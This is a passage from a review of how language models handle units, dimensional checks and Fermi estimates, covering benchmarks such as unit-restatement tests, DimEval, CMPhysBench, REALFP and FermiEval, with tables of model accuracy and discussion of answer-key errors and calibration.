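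Another task was to say which of two paddocks had more carbon. The models were right for 90.5% to 94.6% of 300 pairs, but for only 59% to 71% of the 52 pairs whose concentrations were closest in relative terms. Sasaki and colleagues found a similar pattern, but this one has a simpler cause. The models had to estimate both concentrations before comparing them, and moderate errors in the estimates are enough to reverse the ranking of a close pair. The order in which the paddocks were presented also affected Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored 98.7% when the paddock with more carbon came first and 82.2% when it came second.

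The remaining task tests unit invariance. It asks for the carbon stock, which is the mass of carbon in a layer of soil per hectare of land:

S = C × BD × d × (1 − CF) × 0.1

C is the concentration in g/kg, BD the bulk density of the soil in g/cm³ and d the thickness of the layer in cm. CF is the share of the soil's mass made up of stones and other coarse fragments. The result is in tonnes of carbon per hectare. For soil without stones, at 20 g/kg, 1.3 g/cm³ and 10 cm, the stock is 20 × 1.3 × 10 × 0.1 = 26 t/ha.

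The factor of 0.1 comes from the units. A hectare is 10⁸ cm², so a layer 10 cm thick has a volume of 10⁹ cm³ and a mass of 1.3 × 10⁹ g, or 1.3 million kg. At 20 g of carbon per kilogram, this soil contains 26 million g of carbon, or 26 tonnes. The equation relates what NIST calls numerical values, so other units would need a different factor.

Cheng and colleagues restated one input or the requested output in each scenario. The table shows how each restatement affects the example if the solver keeps using the old formula.

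| Restatement | Correct answer | Answer without conversion | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g/kg becomes 2% | 26 t/ha | 2.6 t/ha | 10 times too small |
| 10 cm becomes 0.1 m | 26 t/ha | 0.26 t/ha | 100 times too small |
| 1.3 g/cm³ becomes 1,300 kg/m³ | 26 t/ha | 26,000 t/ha | 1,000 times too large |
| output in kg/m² instead of t/ha | 2.6 kg/m² | 26 kg/m² | 10 times too large |

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in four versions each, with original or restated units and with or without stones in the soil. They asked every question 20 times and accepted answers within 2% of the correct value. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for soil without stones. The drop in accuracy from restating the units, in percentage points, is an average over soil with and without stones.

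| Model | Original units | Restated units | Cost of restating | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 76.7 | 22.0 | 435 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 33.4 | 754 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 69.7 | 27.8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.2 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 172 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.5 | 68.2 | 21.6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.8 | 61.3 | 28.2 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 13 |

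Six of the seven models scored between 92.8% and 100% in the original units, and restating the units lowered their scores by 22 to 45 points. Mistral, the seventh, lost only a little, but it failed about four in ten of the questions that needed no conversion, so its small loss doesn't show robustness. Using stones, which require one extra multiplication, lowered Mistral's score by 39 points and GPT-5.6 Terra's by 10, but made little difference to most of the others.

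Skipped conversions probably explain many of the errors. For each question, Cheng and colleagues calculated the range covered by the middle half of the 20 answers, as a percentage of the correct value. This spread is 90% if the answers are divided between the correct value and one ten times too small. For the other errors in the table, it is 99% (a hundred times too small), 900% (ten times too large) and 99,900% (a thousand times too large). The largest spreads were 90.0% for Gemini, 99.0% for Grok, 900.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99,900.6% for Claude. On those questions, the models evidently converted the unit in some attempts but not in others.

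This mistake was easy to make because the prompt gave the formula in words and the unit of the result (tonnes per hectare), but not the input units that the factor of 0.1 requires (g/kg, g/cm³ and cm). A solver who follows the instructions literally will enter 2 for a concentration of 2% and get 2.6 t/ha. The test therefore measures both whether a model recognizes that a conversion is needed and whether it can do one. Recognizing the need matters in practice too, but the loss of 22 to 45 points should not be taken as the failure rate for simple conversions.

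The token counts are consistent with this. Even at the lowest setting, Grok generated about 745 reasoning tokens per answer and Gemini about 420. Claude averaged 172 tokens, although the prompt asked for only a number in a fixed format, so it probably wrote out some working. These three models lost at least as much on average as GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek, which generated 11 to 13 tokens. Differences between the models could be hiding a benefit, but a few hundred tokens of working clearly did not solve the problem. If a model has accepted the formula as it stands, more working may only make it apply the formula more carefully.

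Quite different patterns of failure could also produce losses of this size. Each kind of restatement affected seven or eight of the 30 scenarios, so a model that always failed on one kind and never on the others would lose about 25 points. Cheng and colleagues leave studying the conversions separately to future work.

### When models can write out their working

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) describes another experiment on restated units. It generated simple word problems about lengths, distances and volumes, and restated the quantities in 1,000 of them in smaller units. The problems had no formula with hidden units, and both versions asked for the answer in the same named unit. Models could write out their working before giving the answer on a final line.

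Under these conditions, restating the problems did not reduce the accuracy of some very small models. Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning officially disabled, scored 99.5% on the original problems and 99.8% on the restated ones. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family also showed no drop. GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, fell slightly, from 99.7% to 97.1%.

Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% on the original problems to 69.9% on the restated ones. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model must give the total length in metres. It correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres. Of its 301 errors on restated problems, 265 were wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. These errors were concentrated in two types of problem. The model was right 98% of the time when it had to add two volumes, but only 44% of the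 time when it had to multiply a length, as with the boards.

The difference might come from how much working the models write out. On restated problems, the Qwen models typically generated between 168 and 205 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B 53, and Mistral Small 4 11, which is little more than the final line. However, Atta-Duncan did not run the same model with and without working, so other differences between the models could be responsible. Size does not explain the difference, because Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, of which it uses 6.5 billion at a time.

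The experiment also shows that a marking error can look like a model's failure. Another set of problems restated volumes in scientific notation, such as 8.23 × 10³ instead of 8,230. The marking program could not read answers in that form, so it marked many correct answers wrong, and the models scored between 0.5% and 35%. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this, they scored between 89% and 99.6%.

Other evidence on written working is more limited. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* reports that reasoning step by step narrows the gaps in accuracy between measurement systems but makes answers longer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models partial solutions with altered units. In one case, 180 minutes had been changed to 10,800 seconds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the inconsistency and finished the problem in the right unit. By contrast, *Confidence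 Without Cause* (2026) examined the probabilities a Qwen model assigned to possible answers when asked for a meter reading in watts. When the question gave the reading as 0.2 kW instead of 200 W, the probability of the correct answer fell sharply, because the model split its probability between converting the number and copying it.

These results suggest that models can usually make a simple metric conversion if they can write it out and the question makes clear that one is needed. They are much less reliable when they have to answer immediately or when a formula depends on unstated units. The strongest models at high reasoning settings might well notice the hidden units in the soil formula, but there seems to be no published test of this.

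There also seems to be no unit-restatement test that allows a calculator or code, and Cheng and colleagues name such a comparison as a next step. An ordinary calculator would not help with a skipped conversion, because it does not track units and would multiply by whichever number was entered, 2 or 20. Software that stores each number with its unit could convert 2% to 20 g/kg automatically, but only if someone had also recorded the units for the factor of 0.1.

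## Checking dimensions

Physicists often check a formula by comparing the dimensions of its two sides before putting in any numbers. If one side is a time and the other an energy, the formula is wrong. The check takes a few lines of algebra, and software can do it automatically. But the check misses every mistake that leaves the dimensions unchanged.

### The dimensions of the kettle formula

Changing the unit of a quantity never changes its dimension. Huang and colleagues write every dimension as a product of powers of seven basic dimensions. The kettle example uses four of these: length (L), mass (M), time (T) and temperature (Θ). Speed has dimension L T⁻¹ in any unit, and energy has dimension M L² T⁻².

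When someone multiplies or divides quantities, the exponents of their dimensions add or subtract. The two sides of an equation must have the same dimension, just like quantities that someone adds or compares. The kettle formula, t = mcΔT/P, contains these dimensions:

| Quantity | Unit | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| mass m | kg | M |
| specific heat capacity c | J/(kg·K) | L² T⁻² Θ⁻¹ |
| temperature rise ΔT | K | Θ |
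| power P | W | M L² T⁻³ |

The product mcΔT has dimensions M × L² T⁻² Θ⁻¹ × Θ = M L² T⁻², which are those of energy. Dividing by power, which has dimensions M L² T⁻³, leaves T. Both sides of the formula are therefore times, and the formula is dimensionally consistent.

Inverting the fraction gives T⁻¹, which is not a time. Leaving out c or using the water's volume instead of its mass also gives the wrong dimension. The volume mistake would be easy to overlook because 1.5 litres of water has a mass of about 1.5 kg, so the number comes out right. The same formula would give a wrong number for cooking oil.

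Dimensions can supply most of a formula. According to the Buckingham Π theorem, the number of independent dimensionless combinations of a set of quantities is the number of quantities minus the number of independent dimensions among them. The kettle problem has five quantities (t, m, c, ΔT and P) and four dimensions, which leaves one combination, tP/(mcΔT). If no other quantity matters, this combination must be a constant k, so t = k × mcΔT/P. The theorem doesn't give the value of k, which is 1 if all the energy goes into the water and about 1.11 if a tenth escapes. Both values pass the dimensional check.

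### Mistakes with the right dimension

The check misses the kilowatt mistake in the kettle problem because the result, 251,160 seconds, is still a time.

Another mistake is to use the water's final temperature, 373 K (100 °C), instead of the rise of 80 K. This gives 1.5 × 4,186 × 373 / 2,000, or about 1,171 seconds. It also passes a dimensional check, because a temperature and a temperature difference have the same dimension. Checking the units would not help either, because 373 K is already in the unit the formula needs. The mistake is also harder to catch by judging plausibility, since a kettle that takes nearly 20 minutes is less obviously absurd than one that takes three days.

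A dimension check would also have missed most of Mistral Small 4's errors in Atta-Duncan's unit-restatement experiment, because a length that is a hundred times too large still has the dimension of length.

### DimEval and the models of 2023

Huang and colleagues built the first large test of language models' knowledge of dimensions. They started with a knowledge base of 1,778 units, which lists each unit's dimension, its conversion factor and how common it is. By their count, the mathematics engine Wolfram Alpha covered 540 units, and the data behind Park and colleagues' earlier tests covered only 76.

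From this knowledge base and a collection of texts they made DimEval, a benchmark with seven tasks in three groups. "Basic perception" tests whether a model can find the quantities in a text and match a kind of quantity to a suitable unit. "Dimension perception" has three tasks:

- deciding which units are comparable, meaning that they have the same dimension
- choosing a unit with the right dimension for a gap in a sentence
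- working out the dimension of an expression such as joule × metre and choosing a unit that matches it

"Scale perception" tests whether a model can pick the largest of several units and convert one unit to another. Every task except finding quantities has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows DimPerc, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that the researchers fine-tuned on these tasks.

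| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | DimPerc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding quantities | 73.5 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| Matching kinds and units | 46.0 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| Comparable units | 39.9 | 68.9 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dimension of a gap | 47.6 | 44.4 | 62.2 | 99.1 |
| Dimension arithmetic | 19.5 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 66.3 |
| Largest unit | 39.7 | 53.3 | 64.4 | 83.9 |
| Unit conversion | 42.0 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 95.5 |

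GPT-4 did worst on dimension arithmetic, the task closest to checking a formula. Its multiple-choice scores are all multiples of 1/45, so it probably answered only 45 questions per task. If so, it got 14 right in dimension arithmetic, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. With Wolfram Alpha it got 12, a difference too small to show that the tool lowered its score.

DimPerc's much higher scores show that a small model could learn these tasks, but the researchers had trained it on questions of the same kind. They also tested GPT-4 on school mathematics problems in Chinese, replacing some of the units with others of the same dimension. Its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 57.3% on one set and from 65.3% to 34.7% on another. The changed problems required extra conversion steps, so the longer calculations may have caused some of the drop.

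These results describe models that are now three years old, and they shouldn't be taken as evidence about current ones.

### Assigning dimensions in AI Buckingham

*AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system that looks for dimensionless combinations in experimental data. A language model reads a description of a physical problem and assigns a dimension to each quantity. Ordinary software then does the algebra of the Buckingham Π theorem. If the model gets one exponent wrong, the algebra will carry the mistake into the results.

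The researchers tested three small OpenAI models on this first step, using ten problems about flowing fluids, heat and lasers. Each problem had two versions, one of which replaced the name of a quantity with a description. Each model attempted every version ten times, for a total of 200 trials per model. GPT-5 mini compared every answer with records of 247 physical quantities and could send it back once for revision. A trial succeeded only if the model identified all the quantities and gave each the right exponents, and its answer passed this review.

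| Model | Success at first attempt | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

Some of the errors were elementary. In a problem about laser melting, GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time. It also left inverse temperature out of the dimensions of specific heat capacity, which is c in the kettle formula. With that mistake, the two sides of the kettle formula would have different dimensions, and the check would reject a correct formula.

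Other errors involved less familiar quantities. One problem used the integral of a squared velocity over a distance, ∫U² dy. Squared velocity has dimensions L² T⁻², and integrating over a distance adds another length, giving L³ T⁻². GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini left out this length or wrongly added a mass. Each model failed at its first attempt in all 20 of its trials on this problem, then succeeded in all of them after revision. GPT-5 mini made only isolated errors, such as taking η to mean magnetic diffusivity instead of electrical resistivity.

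The first-attempt rates slightly overstate how often the models got dimensions wrong, because some failures had other causes. GPT-4o mini sometimes returned answers in a broken format. In a problem about rough surfaces, every initial assignment was correct, but six trials failed because of faults in the reviewer's corrections and citations.

Even so, GPT-5 mini improved greatly on GPT-4o mini, and it was only a small model from 2025. The gains from revision also show that many errors were easy to fix once the model had the right definitions. Larger current models probably assign the dimensions of common quantities correctly nearly every time, but these trials did not test any.

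### Few unit errors in CMPhysBench

*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found very few dimensional errors in models' answers to hard physics problems, which suggests that models don't often get dimensions wrong. The benchmark has 520 questions, up to graduate level, on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The best of 18 models, Grok 4, answered only 29% correctly.

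The researchers sorted the other 17 models' wrong answers by type of error. Each model made 0 to 7 unit or dimensional errors and 131 to 317 errors in choosing or applying physical concepts. In total, the models made 55 unit or dimensional errors and 4,248 conceptual ones.

This is evidence that dimensions did not make these problems hard. But the problems gave the models few opportunities to get units wrong, because most of the answers are formulas and the prompt restricted the models to the symbols in the question. In this form, the kettle problem would give m, c, ΔT and P as symbols, and the answer for t would be mcΔT/P. With no 2 kW to convert, a model could not make the kilowatt mistake.

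Theoretical physicists often choose units in which the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. Time then has the same dimension as length, and mass the same dimension as 1/length. The correct answer to one CMPhysBench question, a particle's lifetime, has the dimension of 1/mass. This convention removes most unit conversions but lets more wrong formulas pass a dimension check, because some quantities that normally have different dimensions now have the same one.

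The counts of unit errors may be too low. GPT-4o sorted the errors and agreed with experts on 98% of 300 test cases, but unit errors make up less than 1% of the total, so the sample probably contained only two or three. That is too few to show whether GPT-4o reliably recognises them. Wang and colleagues also mention unit handling as one source of the many nearly correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with such low counts.

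Results can be very different on numerical problems. In the wireless engineering test by Tong and colleagues, errors of unit or magnitude were common. Many physics benchmarks can't show how common unit errors are because they don't count them separately. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of Olympiad problems, groups them with arithmetic errors, and *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) has no category for them.

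### Programs that keep track of units

In most programming languages, a power of 2 kW is stored as the number 2, and the programmer has to remember the unit. Some languages, such as F#, let the programmer attach a unit to a number as part of its type, the label that specifies what kind of data it is. The computer can then check for inconsistent units before the program runs.

*A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) defines a small programming language of this kind, with rules stricter than a dimension check. Multiplication and division combine the units, but addition requires identical units, so adding metres to feet is an error even though both are lengths. The programmer has to convert one of them explicitly, and the language allows conversion only between units of the same dimension.

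These rules would catch the kilowatt mistake. Dividing 502,320 joules by 2 kW gives 251,160 joules per kilowatt. If the program must return seconds, the computer rejects this result until the programmer converts it, which gives 251.16 seconds. The rules would miss the mistake if the programmer labeled the 2 as watts. They would also accept 373 K as the temperature rise, unless the program had separate types for temperatures and temperature differences.

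Allen proves that a program in this language has unit invariance if it contains no conversions and no fixed quantities of its own. If it does contain conversions, its answer can depend on the conversion factors, which somebody has to enter correctly. Suppose a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. The first two make a yard 0.9144 metres, so Allen's checker reports a conflict. The checker would miss a wrong factor if no other declaration contradicted it.

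Unit mistakes are common in code written by people. Allen cites a 2017 study in which Ore and colleagues ran an automatic detector on 213 open-source robotics systems and found inconsistent units in 11% of them (about 23). Because this figure counts systems rather than calculations, it can't be compared directly with a language model's error rate. Allen also describes a mistake in a widely used weather model, where an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. The result was too small by a factor of 10¹², but its dimension was still mass.

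The best-known case is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999. Ground software reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds, but the specification required newton-seconds. Both units have the same dimension, but a pound-second is about 4.4 times as large as a newton-second. Types within each program would not have prevented the error if the programs exchanged numbers without units.

### Units in computer-checked proofs

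*Lean4Physics* describes a similar approach for physics proofs. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and adds a library called PhysLib that defines physical quantities and SI units. Lengths, times and speeds have different types, so Lean rejects a statement that equates a length with a time.

The framework, Lean4PHYS, also includes a benchmark of 200 physics problems that people translated into Lean. In one of them, an object's position after time t is (3 m/s²)t² − (2 m/s)t, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6 m/s² and its initial velocity −2 m/s. The researchers gave eight models 16 attempts at each problem, with and without the text of PhysLib in the prompt.

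| Model | Solved without PhysLib in the prompt | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 13.5% |

The eight models gained an average of 11.9 percentage points with PhysLib, but their understanding of dimensions didn't necessarily improve by that much. The problems use PhysLib's definitions, so a model without the library had to write proofs about objects whose definitions it could not look up. DeepSeek-Prover, which specialises in mathematical proofs in Lean, had the best score without the library, with the other specialised provers close to it, but gained little when given the library.

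## Estimating quantities that are not given

Most of the tests described so far supply the quantities a solver needs, but real questions often leave some out. A solver can recall a missing value, as with the heat capacity of water in the kettle problem. It can also estimate the value from rough facts and assumptions, which is the only practical way to work out how much water all the kettles in London boil in a day. Or it can measure the value, for example by timing a kettle with a stopwatch. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another, and a test of estimation easily turns into a test of recall.

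### Estimating what nobody has published

If the answer to an estimation question appears in a model's training data, a correct answer may show only that the model memorized it. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by asking for 178 statistics, many of which had probably never been published. The statistics come from large datasets on health, company finance and job postings, filtered by randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury is within a certain range. A model may have memorized the average weight of all American adults, but it has to adjust that figure for diabetes and blood mercury.

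For comparison, the researchers calculated estimates from a few records picked at random from the same dataset. o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, was more accurate than a five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the job questions. Against estimates from 30 records, the figures were 38%, 51% and 9%. The model's general knowledge was therefore very roughly as useful as five records, which helps when there are no data but is a poor substitute for even a small survey. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, made such large mistakes with units that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

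### A Fermi problem, step by step

Fermi problems are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making good estimates from very little data. The usual method is to break the unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of estimating how many litres of water a school uses each week. Its solution multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student per day by 516 students to get 65,016 litres.

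Suppose another solver assumes a five-day week, 10 litres per student and 1,000 students. The table compares the two sets of factors. The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which is the error in orders of magnitude.

| Factor | Reference | Solver's guess | Guess ÷ reference | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | −0.146 |
| Litres per student per day | 18 | 10 | 0.56 | −0.255 |
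| Students | 516 | 1,000 | 1.94 | +0.287 |
| Product | 65,016 L | 50,000 L | 0.77 | −0.114 |

When factors multiply, their errors multiply too, so the logarithms of the errors add. Here the guess for the number of students is nearly twice the reference, but the other two guesses are too low, so the errors mostly cancel. The final answer is closer to its reference than any of the three guesses is to its own.

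Solvers can't count on errors cancelling. If all three guesses had been too high by a factor of two, the answer would have been eight times too large. If each guess is typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. This is because independent errors on a logarithmic scale grow with the square root of the number of guesses (0.30 × √3 = 0.52 orders of magnitude). Breaking a quantity into factors therefore helps only if the factors are much easier to guess than the quantity.

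In division, unlike multiplication, errors in the same direction cancel and errors in opposite directions compound. One question in Kalyan and colleagues' dataset asks how many jelly beans fill a bucket, and the reference solution divides a bucket of 0.67 cubic feet by a bean of 0.00012 cubic feet to get about 5,583. A 2021 model correctly divided the two volumes, but it made the bucket 134 times too small and the bean 4 times too large, so its answer was 10.

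### REALFP and its score

REALFP is a set of 928 Fermi problems that Kalyan and colleagues collected from websites, quizzes and olympiads. Each problem has a reference answer, a list of supporting facts and a short program that calculates the answer from those facts. Most of the programs have two sub-questions, but 176 have more, up to ten.

A companion set, SYNTHFP, contains 10,000 simpler questions, such as how many Olympic pools would fit in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. They were made from 12 templates and data on about 500 objects. The set is meant to give models practice before they attempt REALFP.

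They defined three tasks of increasing difficulty:

- answering with all the relevant facts supplied, and no others
- answering with 20 facts supplied, only some of them relevant
- answering from the question alone

In each task, a model can state an answer directly or write a program, which a computer then runs. Only the last task requires real estimation, because the others supply the values of the factors.

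The score adapts a rule from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. If A is the reference answer and A′ the model's answer in the same unit, the score is

max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)| / 3)

An exact answer scores 1, and the score drops by a third of a point for each factor of ten by which the answer is off. An answer off by a factor of 2 therefore scores 0.90, and one off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. The 50,000 litres in the table would score 0.96. If the solver correctly wrote 50 cubic metres but the marking program read this as 50 litres, the score would fall to 0.

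Because this rule scores only the final answer, it can reward a wrong method. One question asks how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, and the reference answer is 85,090. A model multiplied 10,000 people in the air by 10 "stations in Europe" to get 100,000, which scores 0.98 even though the calculation makes no sense.

### Scores since 2021

In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from before chatbots, on their training questions. Even after this training, its direct answers on the full task were no better than answering 1,000 to every question. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbot models with prompts of varying detail. Sentinel's web page *REALFP* (2026) reports the most recent result, from a May 2026 test of an unnamed frontier model that showed its reasoning.

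| System | Year of report | Average score on the full task |
|---|---|---|
| T5, writing a program | 2021 | 0.04 |
| T5, answering directly | 2021 | 0.21 |
| Always answering 1,000 | 2021 | 0.22 |
| Small network trained to output a number | 2021 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2025 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2025 | 0.44–0.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2025 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Unnamed frontier model | 2026 | 0.61 |

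The frontier model's median score was 0.737, so half its answers were within a factor of about six of the reference. There seems to be no published REALFP score for any leading model of late 2026. Since the questions and answers have been public for five years, newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The frontier model's average score varied considerably with the size of the answer. It was 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 for answers above a billion and 0.39 for answers below 1. The score barely changed with the number of steps in the reference solution, averaging 0.61 for solutions with up to two steps and 0.60 for those with five or more, although longer chains have more factors to get wrong. The model may have found shorter routes to the answer, or errors in individual factors may not have been its main problem.

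### Doubtful reference answers

Another possible explanation is that many of the apparent errors come from mistakes in the answer key. Kalyan and colleagues warn that the supporting facts aren't always accurate and that each solution is only one way of approaching the question. One solution assumes that a school uses as much water on weekends as on weekdays. Another estimates all the cigarettes ever smoked by multiplying 6.9 trillion a year by 157 years, which assumes that people always smoked at that rate. Someone who more sensibly assumed that average sales were a third as high would lose 0.16 points.

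Sentinel reports some questions where the model was right and the answer key was wrong, including a physics question whose reference solution used the wrong formula. It also asks reviewers to check whether low scores come from ambiguous questions or mismatched units. Liu and colleagues found that models score higher on clearer questions. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on questions that it had itself classified as clear and concise, and 0.35 on the rest. The other two models also scored higher on the clearer questions, but the size of the gap is uncertain because their scores for the two groups don't average out to their overall scores.

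In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) looked for bad reference answers more systematically. They flagged a question if the estimates of 15 models roughly agreed with each other but differed from the reference by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. This picked out 29 of 529 questions. Only four had an independently checkable value, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

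Even if the frontier model had lost a full point on each of the 29 questions, they would explain only about 0.05 of the 0.39 points it lost on average. But the check misses smaller errors, as well as ambiguous questions on which the models disagree. The answer key is good enough to show that models have improved greatly since 2021, but probably not to rank two strong models that score 0.65 and 0.70, because a difference of 0.05 could come from how closely each model's assumptions happen to match the annotators'.

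The results for smaller models add to this doubt. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model run without extended reasoning, had a median error of 0.95 orders of magnitude on nearly the same questions. The frontier model's median score corresponds to an error of 0.79 orders of magnitude. The gap is small for such different models, which suggests that something other than ability, such as the quality of the answer key, is limiting the scores.

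### Confidence intervals on Fermi problems

Answers to Fermi problems are rough estimates, so it's useful to know how far off they might be. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can judge this. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses 1,000 Science Olympiad questions whose answers are given as whole-number exponents of ten, so 3 means 1,000 and −1 means 0.1. They asked models for a range that should contain the correct exponent with a given probability. If a model's 99% ranges are accurate, they contain the correct exponent on about 99 questions out of 100.

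The main test covered small, inexpensive models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok. On average, their 99% intervals contained the reference answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%.

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call a perception tunnel. They assume that the model's knowledge implies a range of possible answers with different probabilities, but that each response uses only a slice of that range. If the slice holds 65% of the total probability, an interval covering 99% of the slice contains the truth only about 64% of the time (0.99 × 0.65), and an interval covering 90% of it contains the truth 58.5% of the time. The theory accounts for the plateau, but so would the simpler theory that models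 give much the same interval whatever level of confidence the prompt requests. The experiments don't distinguish between the two.

Their correction doesn't depend on the theory. It is a standard statistical method called conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to find out how much wider the intervals need to be:

1. Ask the model for an interval from L to U on each of 500 calibration questions.
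2. For each question, calculate how far the true answer y lies outside the interval, max(L − y, y − U). The result is negative if the answer is inside.
3. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest. For 99% intervals, take the 496th as the margin q.
4. On new questions, replace the interval from L to U with one from L − q to U + q.

After this correction, the intervals contained the reference answer about as often as they should. Their score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the answer, also improved by 59% on average at the 99% level. However, the method guarantees that intervals will contain the answer at the intended rate only on average, and only for new questions of the same kind. It widens every interval by the same amount, regardless of how hard the question is.

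GPT-4o mini's token probabilities seem to have reflected its uncertainty better than its stated intervals did. The researchers also built intervals from the probabilities that the model assigned to different powers of ten as the first token of its answer. These intervals contained the reference answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three confidence levels. The last figure is still well short of 99%, but the result resembles Yuchi and colleagues' finding that models contain more information about numbers than they use in their written answers.

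Errors in the answer key affect this test too. One sample question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key lists the power of ten as 13. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 km² and a penny is 19 mm across, so it would take between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 4.2 × 10¹⁴ pennies, depending on how closely they are packed. The right power is therefore 14. A model that confidently answered 14 would count as overconfident, and the correction would widen its intervals to include the key's wrong answers. Errors in the key would have to be very common to explain the whole drop from 99% to 65%, though.

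Renda and colleagues used different questions and somewhat stronger models, and also found that confidence predicted accuracy poorly overall. On the health questions, models tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, but this did not hold reliably for the other two sets.

### Averaging many estimates

Averaging many people's guesses can improve an estimate because some guess too high and others too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether this works with language models. They gave the REALFP questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, collected 2.51 million answers, and combined them in teams of up to 30 using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms.

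To see what averaging can and can't remove, they split the error of each answer into three parts, all in orders of magnitude:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error it makes every time it answers a particular question, and u is the error that varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging repeated answers shrinks only u. If the right answer is 1,000 and a model answers 8,000, 10,000 and 12,500, the geometric mean is 10,000, which is still ten times too large.

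For the typical model, c accounted for about 91% of the variation in error. Averaging N answers is then equivalent to averaging N / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.906) independent ones, which is 1.1 when N is 30. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%, and the largest reduction was 5.4%. If the answers had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

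Combining different models helped a little more, but they too tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors on the same questions ranged from 0.60 to 0.69, even after the researchers adjusted for the general tendency described below. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each, but it was no better than a team of copies of its best member. None of the 4,928 mixtures beat a team of copies of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model.

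Letting the models see and discuss each other's answers mostly made them agree. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error was only 2.1% lower than that of a single answer. Models that revised their own answers without seeing the others' improved about as much. Agreement between copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

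All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. For Qwen3-14B, each additional order of magnitude in the true answer raised the estimate by only about 0.64 orders of magnitude. This may explain part of the frontier model's low scores on very small and very large answers. Guessing near the middle of the usual range is sensible when one has little idea of the answer, so the pattern isn't necessarily a fault in the model's sense of magnitude. The pattern explains only about a sixth of the error that a model repeats on each question. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't know what causes the rest, but they suggest that the models may have learned from similar texts or that the questions may be misleading.

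In another test, five of the models listed factors for a program to multiply. This should have removed arithmetic mistakes, but it increased the error by 0.54 orders of magnitude. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The ordinary prompt required the answer before the reasoning, so the models had probably settled on a number before breaking the problem down. When the program multiplied the factors, the answer did depend on them, and multiplying several bad guesses can give a much worse result than a single bad guess.

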